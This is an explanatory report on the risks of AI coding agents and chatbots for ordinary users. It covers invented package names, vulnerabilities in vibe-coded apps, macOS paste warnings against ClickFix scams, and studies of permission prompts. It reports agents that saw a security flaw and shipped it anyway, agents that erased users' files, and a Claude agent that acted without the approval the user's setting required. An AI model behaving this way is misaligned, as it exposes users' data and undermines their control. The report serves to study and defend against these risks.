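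A waiting period gives security companies time to find malware before most people can install it. According to the blogger Stéphane Robert, pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, has imposed a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026. npm has offered a delay since February but leaves it off by default, and an ordinary user who pastes an `npm install` command will probably never find the setting. A one-day wait is less useful against slopsquatting than against a hijacked popular package. An attacker who expects a model to repeat a name for months loses little by waiting a day.

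People who build websites by vibe coding may get some protection from their hosting company. Vercel's *Blocking malicious npm packages before and during installation* describes checks that the company now runs when it builds a customer's site. The customer doesn't have to do anything, but the checks cover only packages already on a blocklist.

### Why "it exists" does not mean "it is safe"

The common advice to check that a package exists before installing it adds no protection against invented packages, because the installer already checks this, and a package that an attacker has registered passes. In *Package Hallucinations* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues warn that AI tools have the same problem if they compare their answers with a list of existing packages.

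An AI can also recommend a package that exists but is the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of AI inventions and found all four on PyPI. An AI may recommend one of them, `tabula`, for extracting tables from PDF files, but the package that does this is `tabula-py`. `tabula` formats plain-text tables, has nothing to do with PDFs, and was last updated in 2012. Installing it would only waste the user's time, but nothing would warn them that it was the wrong package.

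A package's history is more informative, though attackers can fake parts of it by writing convincing documentation and setting up a realistic project page. A high download count proves little, since Lanyado's empty package was downloaded thousands of times. Durnas recommends checking who published the package and when, and whether that fits the package's description. This is probably the best of these checks, but an ordinary user would first have to know who should have published it.

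Raj and Sahu built a tool that automates part of this work. It first checks whether a package exists, then uses a classifier to judge the package's name and registry record. In tests with 300 prompts, only 76% of runs produced code with no invented packages.

Asking a chatbot whether a package exists can also help, although a real package can still contain malware. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages, three answered correctly more than 75% of the time. Asking "Does this package exist?" is therefore better than asking "How do I use this package?", which assumes that it does.

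An ordinary user can avoid much of the risk by asking the AI for a solution that needs no extra packages, which is often possible for small jobs because Python comes with many tools. If a package is necessary, the maker's own website is usually a better place than a chatbot to get the install command. Hugging Face's instructions, for example, would have given the correct name. Official documentation can be wrong too, but in the September experiment only about 2% of the websites searched had files that pointed to an unclaimed name.

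## Insecure code that its user believes to be safe

A command that deletes a folder, or installs malware under a name an AI invented, does its damage as soon as it runs. But AI-written code can do exactly what its user asked for and still contain a vulnerability, a weakness that someone else can exploit months later.

Suppose the owner of a small clinic asks an AI for an app that lets patients read their own records. A patient logs in and opens a page whose web address ends in 41, their record number. If the patient changes 41 to 42, the app should block the request, because record 42 belongs to someone else. But if the AI's code doesn't check who owns a record each time someone requests it, the app will show the patient another person's record.

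The owner would probably never notice the flaw, because logging in and opening a record both work and no error appears. A programmer might find it by reading the code or trying a different number, but an ordinary user would first have to know that such a check should exist.

### The Stanford experiment

One of the first controlled experiments on this problem took place at Stanford University in 2022. For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) asked 47 people to write short programs in which it was easy to make a security mistake. They gave 33 of them an AI assistant, and the other 14 worked without one. Both groups could search the web. About 85% of the participants were university students and the rest were professionals.

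The assistant used a version of Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote code on request but did not run or test it. Participants had up to two hours for six tasks in three programming languages. The researchers later dropped one task because its wording was too vague.

Two researchers rated every answer by criteria set for each task. In one task, the program had to open only files in a permitted folder. An answer counted as secure if it blocked two known ways of reaching files outside that folder, partially secure if it blocked one, and insecure if it blocked neither.

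| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. In the folder task, the assistant often wrote code that only checked whether a file's address began with the folder's name. This check looks right, but an address can begin that way and still lead outside the folder. Most people who solved the task securely already knew this or found it on the web, and the researchers suspect that those with the assistant searched less.

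On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Participants whose answers were insecure trusted the assistant more. In the folder task, their average trust score was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. One participant, who admitted to being very weak at JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did".

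The first finding is weaker than its reputation suggests. Only 14 people worked without the assistant, so each of them moved that group's results by seven percentage points. When the researchers adjusted for experience and security training, the assistant's effect across all tasks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The paper is also inconsistent about how many people without the assistant wrote code open to attack in the database task. The text gives 7%, but the table gives 21%, and only the table's figure fits the other results for that task. With the 21% figure, the gap between this group and the assistant group's 36% is much smaller.

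The experiment also left out ordinary users, since participants first had to show that they could follow a simple piece of code. The results would probably have been worse for people who can't program. In 87% of the secure answers, the participant had significantly changed the AI's code, which an ordinary user could not have done.

### Later experiments found no clear difference

Experiments with newer assistants have not confirmed that AI help makes programmers' code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers build a small website with user accounts. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers scored each working website from 0 to 5, giving one point for each of five common weaknesses the developer had avoided.

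The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, all less than half marks. The groups with AI scored higher, the opposite of Stanford's result, but the differences were not statistically significant. Developers with no security experience seemed to gain the most, averaging 2.68 with paid Gemini and 1.80 without AI, though each of those groups had only about 20 people. Programming experience did make a significant difference, and the researchers concluded that Gemini could not fully replace it.

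In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues asked 44 professional developers to do one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The tasks involved connecting securely to a server and getting permission to read someone's Gmail account. Copilot helped people write code that worked, but it did not make the code significantly more secure. With or without Copilot, nobody produced a fully secure solution, but many thought they had.

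Older studies were mixed too. According to Jost and colleagues, one study of 58 students found that those using an AI assistant made at most 10% more security errors than those without one, and another found that Copilot's users wrote more secure code when the problem was hard. Some of these studies were too small to detect a modest difference, so they don't prove that AI and human code are equally safe. Together they still make it hard to argue that using an assistant generally makes a programmer's code worse.

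The finding about false confidence has held up better, although the AI may not be its main cause, since Copilot's users were also overconfident without it. Programmers also rarely ask an AI for security. Only two of Mousavi and colleagues' participants mentioned security in their requests, even though they had been told it would be evaluated. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), none of 14 developers mentioned security in their first request, and only two noticed unstated security problems without a hint. Most of the 14 had said they did not fully trust AI with security.

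None of these experiments tested people who can't program. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, looked for research on how chatbots affect the security habits of non-programmers and found none. The closest evidence is probably Virk and Liu's small study, in which marketing and sales staff missed serious flaws in AI-written data analyses.

Whether AI code is safer than human code matters for a programmer, who would otherwise write the app by hand. But the clinic's owner would not have written an app at all without AI, so AI can lead to many more insecure apps online even if its code is no worse than a programmer's.

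### What researchers found in 200 published apps

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched GitHub for projects where an AI had started the project and written at least 90% of the code. They found 9,041, made with Claude Code or with Lovable, a platform for building apps by conversation. Nearly all were web apps, and half had taken about eight days or less. The researchers picked 200 at random from the 984 web apps that were online and open to the public.

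AI agents audited each app four times and produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. The researchers merged the duplicates and had another agent test whether each weakness was real. Two researchers then checked what was left. A weakness counted only if both judged it exploitable and an AI had introduced it. That left 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 apps, or 91%. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity.

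The flaw in the clinic example is of the most common type. In 64% of the apps, people could see or do something without the app properly checking whether they were allowed to. One of these apps belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large amount of customer information.

Of the vulnerabilities, 55.5% arose because the code broke a security rule that the user had never mentioned. Others came from unfinished code. One app's login page looked up the customer's email address but had only a note to add a password check later. Nobody added it, so the app went online with a login that needed only an email address.

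In another 6% of cases, security depended on a step that the agent left to the user. One app saved database backups in the project folder, on the assumption that the user would keep them out of the public copy of the code. The user published the whole folder, including people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. An experienced programmer would probably have excluded the backups routinely, but someone who had only described an app in conversation had no reason to think that any files needed to be left out.

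The 91% figure shows that an app can be online and working while it has serious flaws that nobody has dealt with. It does not show that AI writes worse code than people do, because the researchers did not audit human-written apps in the same way. All the apps had public code, and some were probably hobby projects with few users. Some of their makers, particularly those who used Claude Code, may have been programmers.

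### Agents that noticed the risk and left it

Deng and colleagues also tested whether agents would repeat the same mistakes. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature. They ran each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total. The flaw came back in 434 runs (26%). This rate doesn't apply to ordinary requests, because the test used only tasks in which an AI had already introduced a vulnerability.

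In 90 of the 434 runs, the agent's record of its work showed that it had recognized the danger. It often wrote a warning, a code comment or a recommendation, but still delivered the insecure version. A comment is useless to someone who doesn't read code, and a recommendation to "add authorization checks" doesn't help much more.

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request from a non-expert, mid-range model | 25.7% |
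| Same request, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same request, to an agent with added security instructions | 11.9% |
| Same request, plus a demand for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Same request, plus a demand to review the changes | 23.8% |
| Same request, stronger model | 26.2% |
| Same request, weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

The results for "ready for production" are good news for ordinary users, who can add those words without understanding security. Neither asking the agent to review its own work nor paying for the strongest model helped much. The detailed request did worst, apparently because the agent followed the instructions literally and used less judgment. A user who copies technical wording from a website to sound professional may therefore get a less secure app.

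No condition removed the risk, and the same request to the same agent produced secure code only some of the time. Deng and colleagues advise treating such apps as prototypes and not casually exposing them to real users.

### Comparing AI and human code in everyday work

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, did compare AI-written code with human-written code. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to make their work with coding agents public. In vibe-coded sessions the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the programmer kept. In collaborative sessions both wrote some, and in human-only sessions the agent helped in other ways, such as explaining code. The researchers then counted the new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines:

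| Who wrote the code | Earlier version of the study | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (vibe coding) | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Both | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Human only | 0.08 | 0.12 |

In the September data, vibe-coded changes introduced one vulnerability in roughly every 2,100 lines, about four times the human-only rate. In the first release, the rate was nine times the human-only rate. The September data cover more than three times as many sessions, from 707 projects instead of 205, so the size of the gap evidently depends a good deal on which projects are sampled.

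It also depends on what counts as a vulnerability. The researchers ran Semgrep, a static analyzer, on each project before and after every change and counted the new warnings. A static analyzer reads code without running it and looks for patterns known to be risky. It can easily spot a line that inserts a visitor's text into a shell command, for instance, because the risky pattern is visible in the code.

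But a static analyzer can count weaknesses that do little harm. A third of the new warnings came from a single rule about automated jobs on GitHub. The rule flags jobs that refer to outside code by a label that the code's owner could later move to a different version. This is a real weakness, but a visitor can't use it to open another customer's record. A project just setting up such jobs will also get more of these warnings than one that set them up years ago, whoever writes the code.

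The analyzer can also miss the worst flaws. The clinic's app lacks a permission check, but the rest of its code may look normal. Only someone who knows what the app is for can tell that patients shouldn't see each other's records. Egli and Balebako (2026) note in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* that static analysis leaves out context and what happens when the program runs. Since missing permission checks were the most common flaw in the 200 apps, Semgrep may have missed much of what makes vibe-coded apps dangerous.

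The three groups may also differ in the kind of work they cover. People may choose vibe coding for new projects, quick experiments or parts of a program they don't know well, and write the code themselves for small changes to mature projects. In the earlier version of the study, vibe-coded changes also removed more vulnerabilities, 0.52 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.04 for human-only changes, which suggests that they more often touched the kind of code Semgrep checks. Vibe coding still added more vulnerabilities than it removed, and by a wider margin than the other two groups.

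Fairer comparisons are hard to arrange. Egli and Balebako describe one study that gave the AI instructions extracted from finished human code, so the AI and the humans had different tasks. In another, one person wrote all the human code. They found that such studies contradict each other about whether people or AI write safer code. SWE-chat is useful because it records real work, but its participants were early adopters who chose to share their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the recording tool. Its results are a reason to suspect that unreviewed AI code is riskier, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to the AI.

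### The people whose data the app holds

A vulnerable app can hurt people who never chose to rely on AI. The healthcare provider's app exposed its customers, who probably had no idea that an AI had written it. In other cases, the person harmed had chosen to use the AI. A photographer lost his own files when his agent erased his drive, and Kayser-Bril mentions an entrepreneur who vibe-coded a tool for his tax returns and exposed his own tax credentials.

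They also have few ways to protect themselves, and a leaked medical record can't be made private again. A customer can't inspect the app's code or tell from a polished design whether the permission checks work. The maker may never learn of a leak, because copying data leaves the original in place.

The problem can affect many apps at once. A public vulnerability record from 2025, cited by Deng and colleagues, describes sites built with Lovable whose databases did not adequately restrict who could read which entries, so attackers could access users' data without logging in. Lovable has reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day, so even an occasional mistake by its agent could expose many people.

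Deng and colleagues argue that responsibility currently falls on the wrong person. The agent does most of the design and writes nearly all the code, but many agents leave security review and maintenance to the user, who may not know what either involves. The user still decides whether to put other people's data into the app, but can't decide sensibly if nobody has explained the risk in terms they understand.

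### Should an unresolved risk block publication?

Deng and colleagues propose that when an agent knows of a security risk, it should not be able to finish its work with just a warning, but only after someone fixes the risk. Before an app goes online, the agent should also automatically check a few essentials, such as whether secret files are about to become public and whether default passwords are still in use.

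The case for blocking is strong when the user can't judge the warning. Even Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A person who has just watched their app work will be tempted to dismiss a technical warning about it. A block doesn't require them to understand the problem, because they can tell the agent to fix it. Publication is a natural point for a check, because a flaw can't expose customers on the internet until then. Professional teams often do a review at the same stage.

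Blocking code only when the agent recognizes a risk would not be enough, though. The agent acknowledged the risk in only 90 of the 434 runs that produced insecure code, so even a perfect block of this kind would have stopped about one in five. Catching the rest would require a separate audit.

The study's method gives some idea of how well an automatic audit might work. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities and confirmed 1,186 of them, so blocking an app for every suspected vulnerability would have caused many false alarms. But after an agent tested whether each one was exploitable, 1,287 remained, and the researchers confirmed 92% of those, which is accurate enough to make blocking plausible. The initial audits needed a lot of computing, with an average of about 14 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and nearly 40 minutes of computing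 time per app. Running one audit instead of four would use less but might miss more vulnerabilities.

Blocking every app with a vulnerability would also have kept 91% of the audited apps offline, including some that hold no personal data. People would look for ways around such a rule, and someone using an agent on their own computer could upload the finished files to another host. A narrower rule seems more workable, such as blocking only apps that store other people's information and have a serious flaw, like a missing password check or records that any visitor can open. A company that builds and hosts its users' apps could enforce this most easily.

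Nobody appears to have tested such a block on real users, so it is unclear how many would fix the problem and how many would publish elsewhere. The result would depend largely on whether they could override the block. A "publish anyway" button would turn it back into a warning and leave the decision to someone who can't assess the risk and whose own data may not be at stake.

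## Apple's warning when a command is pasted into Terminal

macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026, introduced two alerts for commands pasted into Terminal. One is a warning that the user can override, and the other blocks the command with no override. Apple didn't mention the warning in its release notes, so users first learned of it when it appeared on their screens. *Apple reveals why macOS might block your Terminal prompt* (Christoffel, 2026) reported on 15 June that Apple had explained the alerts in a support document.

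### A warning and a block

The warning is headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked". Apple tells the user that the Mac is unharmed and that scammers often use websites, "chat agents", apps, files or phone calls to get people to paste text into Terminal. The user can click "Don't Paste" or "Paste Anyway".

The block has a similar heading, "Malware Detected, Paste Blocked". It appears when macOS finds known malware in a command, according to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* notes that the block has no "Paste Anyway" button. Users can report a mistake to Apple. A third alert covers malicious scripts, and users can override it for some saved files.

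According to *Terminal and script protections*, part of Apple's security guide, the warning depends on who is pasting and which app the text came from, not on what the command does. The block relies on XProtect, the Mac's built-in malware scanner, which follows the programs that the command starts, checks the internet addresses involved against a list of malicious ones, and looks for behavior typical of malware. The block also works in other companies' terminal programs, while the warning covers only Apple's.

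XProtect can therefore detect threats that reading the command would not reveal. In the attacks that used shared chatbot conversations, the pasted line mainly fetched a script from elsewhere, and XProtect can react to that script if it recognizes its source or behavior. If the attacker uses a new address and the malware behaves in an unfamiliar way, the warning is the only protection left.

### When the warning appears

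Apple shows the warning only when three conditions hold:

- The user has not opened Terminal for more than 30 days.
- The Mac has no common developer tools, such as Xcode, Apple's program for making apps.
- The text comes from one of certain apps, including popular web browsers, Mail, Messages and other common messaging apps.

The warning also stays off for the first 24 hours after someone sets up a new Mac.

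*macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026), on Michael Tsai's blog, collects findings from people who experimented with the warning before Apple explained it. Adam Codega reported that even the words "hello world" could trigger it, and that Terminal compares the source app with a list of 74 apps. Apple's guide gives examples of these apps but not the full list. Ferdous Saljooki's instructions for making the warning appear on a test Mac include clearing a record that the user has already acknowledged it. This suggests that clicking "Paste Anyway" may affect later warnings, though Apple doesn't mention this.

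Other writers assumed that the warning depended on what the command contained. In Tom's Guide's *I put Apple’s new macOS ClickFix warnings to the test*, a journalist had Google's Gemini write a harmless command that looked suspicious, and was surprised when the warning appeared. According to Apple, any text from the browser would have triggered it. After talking to Apple's security team, Snell (2026) wrote in *Apple escalates macOS defenses while honoring its open nature* that macOS looks for specific strings, but Apple's guide contradicts this.

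Someone who thinks Apple has checked a pasted command may take the lack of a warning as approval. Dr. Drang, a blogger who uses Terminal regularly, copied a command from a browser and pasted it into Terminal. No warning appeared, and the command downloaded and ran a script that deleted a folder of test files.

Snell calls the check for developer tools a clever way to protect novices without getting in the way of experts. The check relies on only programmers having these tools, which vibe coding has made less true. Someone who can't read code may have Xcode because an AI told them to install it, and they would then count as an expert under Apple's conditions.

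### What the user has to decide

Apple advises users not to paste a command unless they are sure what it does and where it came from. An ordinary user who gets a command from a chatbot can't be sure of either.

People who can't read code can't tell what a command does from its text, and the warning doesn't display the text anyway. A reader quoted in MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* complained about this, though seeing the command again would mostly help people who can read it. Ordinary users have only the chatbot's explanation, and if the command is wrong or malicious, the explanation may be too.

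Knowing that a command came from ChatGPT doesn't tell the user what shaped the answer. The model may have gotten the command wrong or picked it up from a web page that an attacker wrote. In the December 2025 infection, the malicious command was on a page on OpenAI's own site.

Apple then says that people can click "Paste Anyway" if they are certain the command is from a trusted source, without repeating that they should know what it does. Most people who ask ChatGPT for help presumably trust it, so they could follow this advice and still install the malware.

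The mention of "chat agents" may make some users reconsider. However, the same warning appears for a command that frees up disk space and for one that steals passwords, so users learn nothing from it about their own command. If they click "Paste Anyway" and the command fixes their problem, they may decide the warning was a false alarm and ignore the next one.

A user can click "Don't Paste" without answering either question, and can still ask the chatbot for a method that uses menus. For someone who can't read commands, the most practical version of Apple's advice is never to click "Paste Anyway".

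### Which harms the alerts can reach

| Situation | Warning | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Someone new to Terminal pastes a scammer's command from a browser | Appears | Works if macOS recognizes the malware |
| The same person pastes a chatbot's well-meant but faulty command | Appears, but only mentions scams | Finds no malware |
| Someone who used Terminal last week pastes a scammer's command | Does not appear | Works if macOS recognizes the malware |
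| An AI agent runs a harmful command itself | Does not appear, because nobody pasted anything | Not designed for this |

The warning can interrupt a faulty command because it appears regardless of what the command contains. But its text is about scammers, so a user who is sure no scammer is involved has little reason to stop. If ChatGPT gave a novice a command that emptied the wrong folder, the novice could still click "Paste Anyway" and run it, and XProtect would not block it because it contains no malware.

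Neither alert would have helped in the cases of the home-folder deletion or the family photographs, because the agents ran the commands themselves. The alerts also don't protect against security flaws in an app.

### Evidence from browser warnings

No published figures show how many people heed Apple's warning. PC Perspective's *Apple's Latest macOS Tahoe 26.4 Update Hopes To Protect Against ClickFix* (2026) predicts that many will paste anyway, but this is a guess. The available data comes from web browsers, where researchers have measured responses to security warnings on a very large scale.

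Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted what people did after 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The data came from people using their own computers who had agreed to share usage statistics. These are the shares of warnings that people clicked through to reach the page:

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
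| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm the site's identity or a secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

On their own computers, people turned back from more than three-quarters of the malware warnings, which was much better than many security experts expected. Laboratory studies had found that most people ignored warnings, but in one of them over 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced them to click through.

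Users have less reason to heed Apple's warning than the malware warnings in the study. Nearly all of those were correct, because the browser had found the site on a list of dangerous ones. Apple's warning appears without any evidence against the command. In that respect it is closer to the identity warnings, which often resulted from a badly configured but legitimate website, and which people ignored far more often.

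Apple's warning may also be less effective when people trust the source of the command, such as ChatGPT. The share of people who clicked through Chrome's malware warning varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week. Akhawe and Felt suspected that this was partly because Chrome sometimes warned about a well-known site that had loaded something, such as an ad, from a dangerous address, and people who trusted the site didn't believe the warning.

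On the other hand, Apple's warning is rare, so people have little chance to develop the approval fatigue seen with agents' permission prompts. Ordinary users may also be more cautious than programmers. In several comparisons, probably more skilled users, those on Linux or test versions of a browser, clicked through warnings more often. Linux users clicked through Firefox's malware warning 18.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% for Windows users. But Linux users were the least likely to click through Chrome's malware warning.

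A warning's design also affects how often people heed it, though adding clicks may not help by itself. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's users bypassed it more often. Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning with visual cues that favored the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Apple could probably improve its warning in the same way, but nobody outside the company knows what share of people heed it now.

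### Equivalents in Windows and browsers

Windows Terminal has had a paste warning for years, but it appears when the text contains a line break, regardless of its source, so it can flag a harmless list of commands and miss a malicious command on a single line. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, points out in *Attack Techniques* (2024), a post on his blog text/plain, that the warning helps only if the user has some idea that they might be under attack.

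Many Windows frauds bypass Terminal and send the victim to the Run box, which opens with two keys and accepts commands. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) advises organizations to teach people to recognize the fraud and to disable the Run box for those who don't need it. Disabling it suits a company with an IT department, but a home user is unlikely to know the setting exists. Victims can also still enter commands elsewhere in Windows. TechRadar's *New ClickFix campaign can deploy powerful multi-stage malware directly through Windows Terminal* reported that Microsoft was warning in September 2026 about a campaign that had people paste commands into PowerShell.

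Windows could do something closer to what Apple does. Chrome and Firefox attach a hidden record of the source page to copied text. Lawrence explains that a program receiving the text could read this record and ask the user before accepting the paste. He is wary of warning people about every paste because he reckons that 99.99% are harmless. Apple's three conditions are one way to avoid doing so.

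In a similar fraud more than a decade ago, scammers persuaded people to paste code into their browser's address bar and took over their Facebook accounts. Browser makers responded by removing the prefix that made pasted text run as code, so anyone who wanted to run it had to type the prefix by hand. Chrome and Firefox now also block pasting into their developer tools by default. These measures require more effort than clicking "Paste Anyway", but very few people need to run code from an address bar, whereas chatbots regularly give people commands for Terminal.

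### A pause or a change of habit

Supporters of the warning think a pause can stop the fraud. Tom's Guide calls it a "stop-and-think" moment, and Privacy Guides expects it to help people who may not know what Terminal is (*macOS 26.4 Brings New Terminal Security Feature to Stop Malicious Commands*, 2026). Chris (2026), in *ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit*, describes a real case in which Apple's new Terminal protection blocked a malicious command that Mac users had reached through a fake HBO Max ad on Reddit.

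Snell writes that scammers used to talk people through Apple's warnings about apps it had not checked, until Apple made those warnings so hard to bypass that most scammers moved on to Terminal. This history supports adding obstacles in general, but it is less encouraging about the Terminal warning, because a scammer can easily talk someone through a single click.

Scammers who depend on long pasted commands don't seem to be getting desperate, a possibility Snell also raises. Palmer (2026) reports in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* that the security company ReliaQuest found ClickFix was the leading way to deliver malware on Windows and Macs combined. In July, SC Media's *New macOS stealer uses social engineering and coercion* (2026) described Mac malware that had affected at least 100 victims in 33 countries in about two months, with infections that began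 when a command was pasted into Terminal. It is unclear how many of those victims had macOS 26.4 or saw a warning.

Howard Oakley, who had already criticized chatbots for sending people to Terminal, thinks Apple is addressing the wrong problem. In The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac*, he calls the new defenses important but expects attackers to keep finding other methods, as they did within weeks of the update. He finds it bizarre that someone who normally uses a Mac through windows and menus will paste a line of gibberish into Terminal. Oakley, a former medical practitioner, compares Apple's approach to healthcare systems that spend most of their money on treatment and too little on prevention.

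Oakley puts some of the blame on Apple. A later column, The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026), describes official instructions that told administrators to copy and paste a nearly unreadable command to search a Mac's log. Apple also removed Network Utility, an app for diagnosing connection problems, and referred people to commands instead. He calls this training for a ClickFix attack.

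He offers no data to show that people who often paste legitimate commands are more likely to paste a malicious one, and changing the habits of millions of people would take far longer than adding an alert. Still, Apple's conditions for showing the warning strengthen his case. It doesn't appear for people who have opened Terminal in the past 30 days, so someone who asks a chatbot for help once a year will see it, but someone who pastes a command every week won't. The people who most often paste commands they can't read therefore get the least protection from the warning and have to rely on XProtect recognizing the malware.

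## Whether clearer permission prompts and standing rules help

Apple's paste warning doesn't describe the particular command a user is pasting. A prompt could instead explain in plain words what an action would do. People could also set standing rules, such as "never delete anything", so that they don't have to judge each request. Two experiments in 2026 tested these ideas on emails, purchases and documents. Clearer prompts led people to approve fewer harmful requests, but people who set standing rules allowed more actions they hadn't requested.

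### Three ways to supervise an assistant

In August 2026 Yan recruited US residents from outside the software industry through UserTesting, a platform for online studies. The 113 people in the final sample each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for what the person had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Everyone saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions.

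One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that the person had not requested. The remaining 35 set rules before the day began, choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

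| | Approving each action | Automatic review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8), though this gap narrowly missed statistical significance after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time compared with approving each action, although in a longer trial they might have saved enough time to justify the effort of setting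 them.

The automatic review reduced the number of harmless requests people saw, but it did not stop any of the seven actions itself, and people were no better at refusing them. This is some evidence that people won't read prompts carefully even if software shows them only the doubtful ones. But a session of 18 actions leaves little time for approval fatigue to develop, so fewer prompts might help more over a working day.

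### Why the rules protected people less

Most of the rules didn't decide anything. The 35 people set 140 rules between them, and 114 were "Ask me first". Only 16 were "Never" and 10 were "Do it automatically". The group faced 245 unrequested actions in total (seven each), which went as follows:

| Rule | Actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask me first | 199 | 133, after the person approved | 66, after the person refused |
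| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| **Total** | **245** | **148** | **97** |

People had therefore approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. "Ask me first" would have done little harm if people had refused as often as those asked to approve every action, but they said yes to two-thirds of these prompts.

The groups' approval rates are not directly comparable, because anyone who had chosen "Never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the most cautious people didn't answer some of the prompts. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even counting the actions blocked by "Never" rules, 60% of all the unrequested actions ran in the rules group, compared with 40% among people asked to approve each action.

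Yan also added people to the rules group after the other groups were full. Without these late additions, the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 people remained in the rules group.

The experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps having chosen "Ask me first" made them feel they had already taken care of the risk. All the groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a design protects people.

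Choosing "Ask me first" was often sensible. Choosing "Never" for all four categories would have blocked all seven unrequested actions but also six of the 11 requested ones, including the airport ride. For private information, "Never" would not have blocked any requested action, because the assistant did not need any private information for those tasks. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it for that category, though they could not have known in advance that the information would not be needed.

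People may also want an action they didn't request. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many people would welcome such a call. It is harder to see why 17 of 29 approved permanently deleting an old timesheet they had not mentioned. That request is also the most similar to the file losses that coding agents have caused.

People do not always stick to their earlier preferences. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants what an assistant should do in similar situations. Under "Ask me first", 56 of the actions that later triggered a prompt matched a situation where the person had answered "Never", and people approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons once they saw the details, but the "ask" rule let them change their minds just as the assistant was proposing something that sounded helpful.

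Yan suggests showing people examples of an "ask" rule's prompts before they choose the rule. An agent could also suggest narrower rules based on earlier answers, such as allowing messages to one person. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference, so the person should at least confirm a rule based on them. In their survey of practitioners, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred an agent to ask each time.

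### Rules in commercial agents

Existing products offer similar choices, but their labels can be misleading. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". It still created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected, then wrote that it had inferred permission from the user's request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

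A draft does little harm, and the user had asked for one. But someone who chooses "Needs approval" reasonably expects a prompt, and the only stricter setting blocked the tool completely.

Permission can also be hard to take back. After Michael and Roesner allowed a Claude Cowork session to use or delete files in a folder, they found no way to withdraw that permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but the old session still had it when they reopened that session.

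In Claude Code, rules for shell commands apply to the text of a command, not to what it does. An ordinary user who blocks the usual deletion program may think they have blocked deletion, but the rule may not apply when the agent writes the same command differently, and it doesn't cover other programs that delete files. Anthropic states that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox for limits that have to hold.

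### Four prompts for the same request

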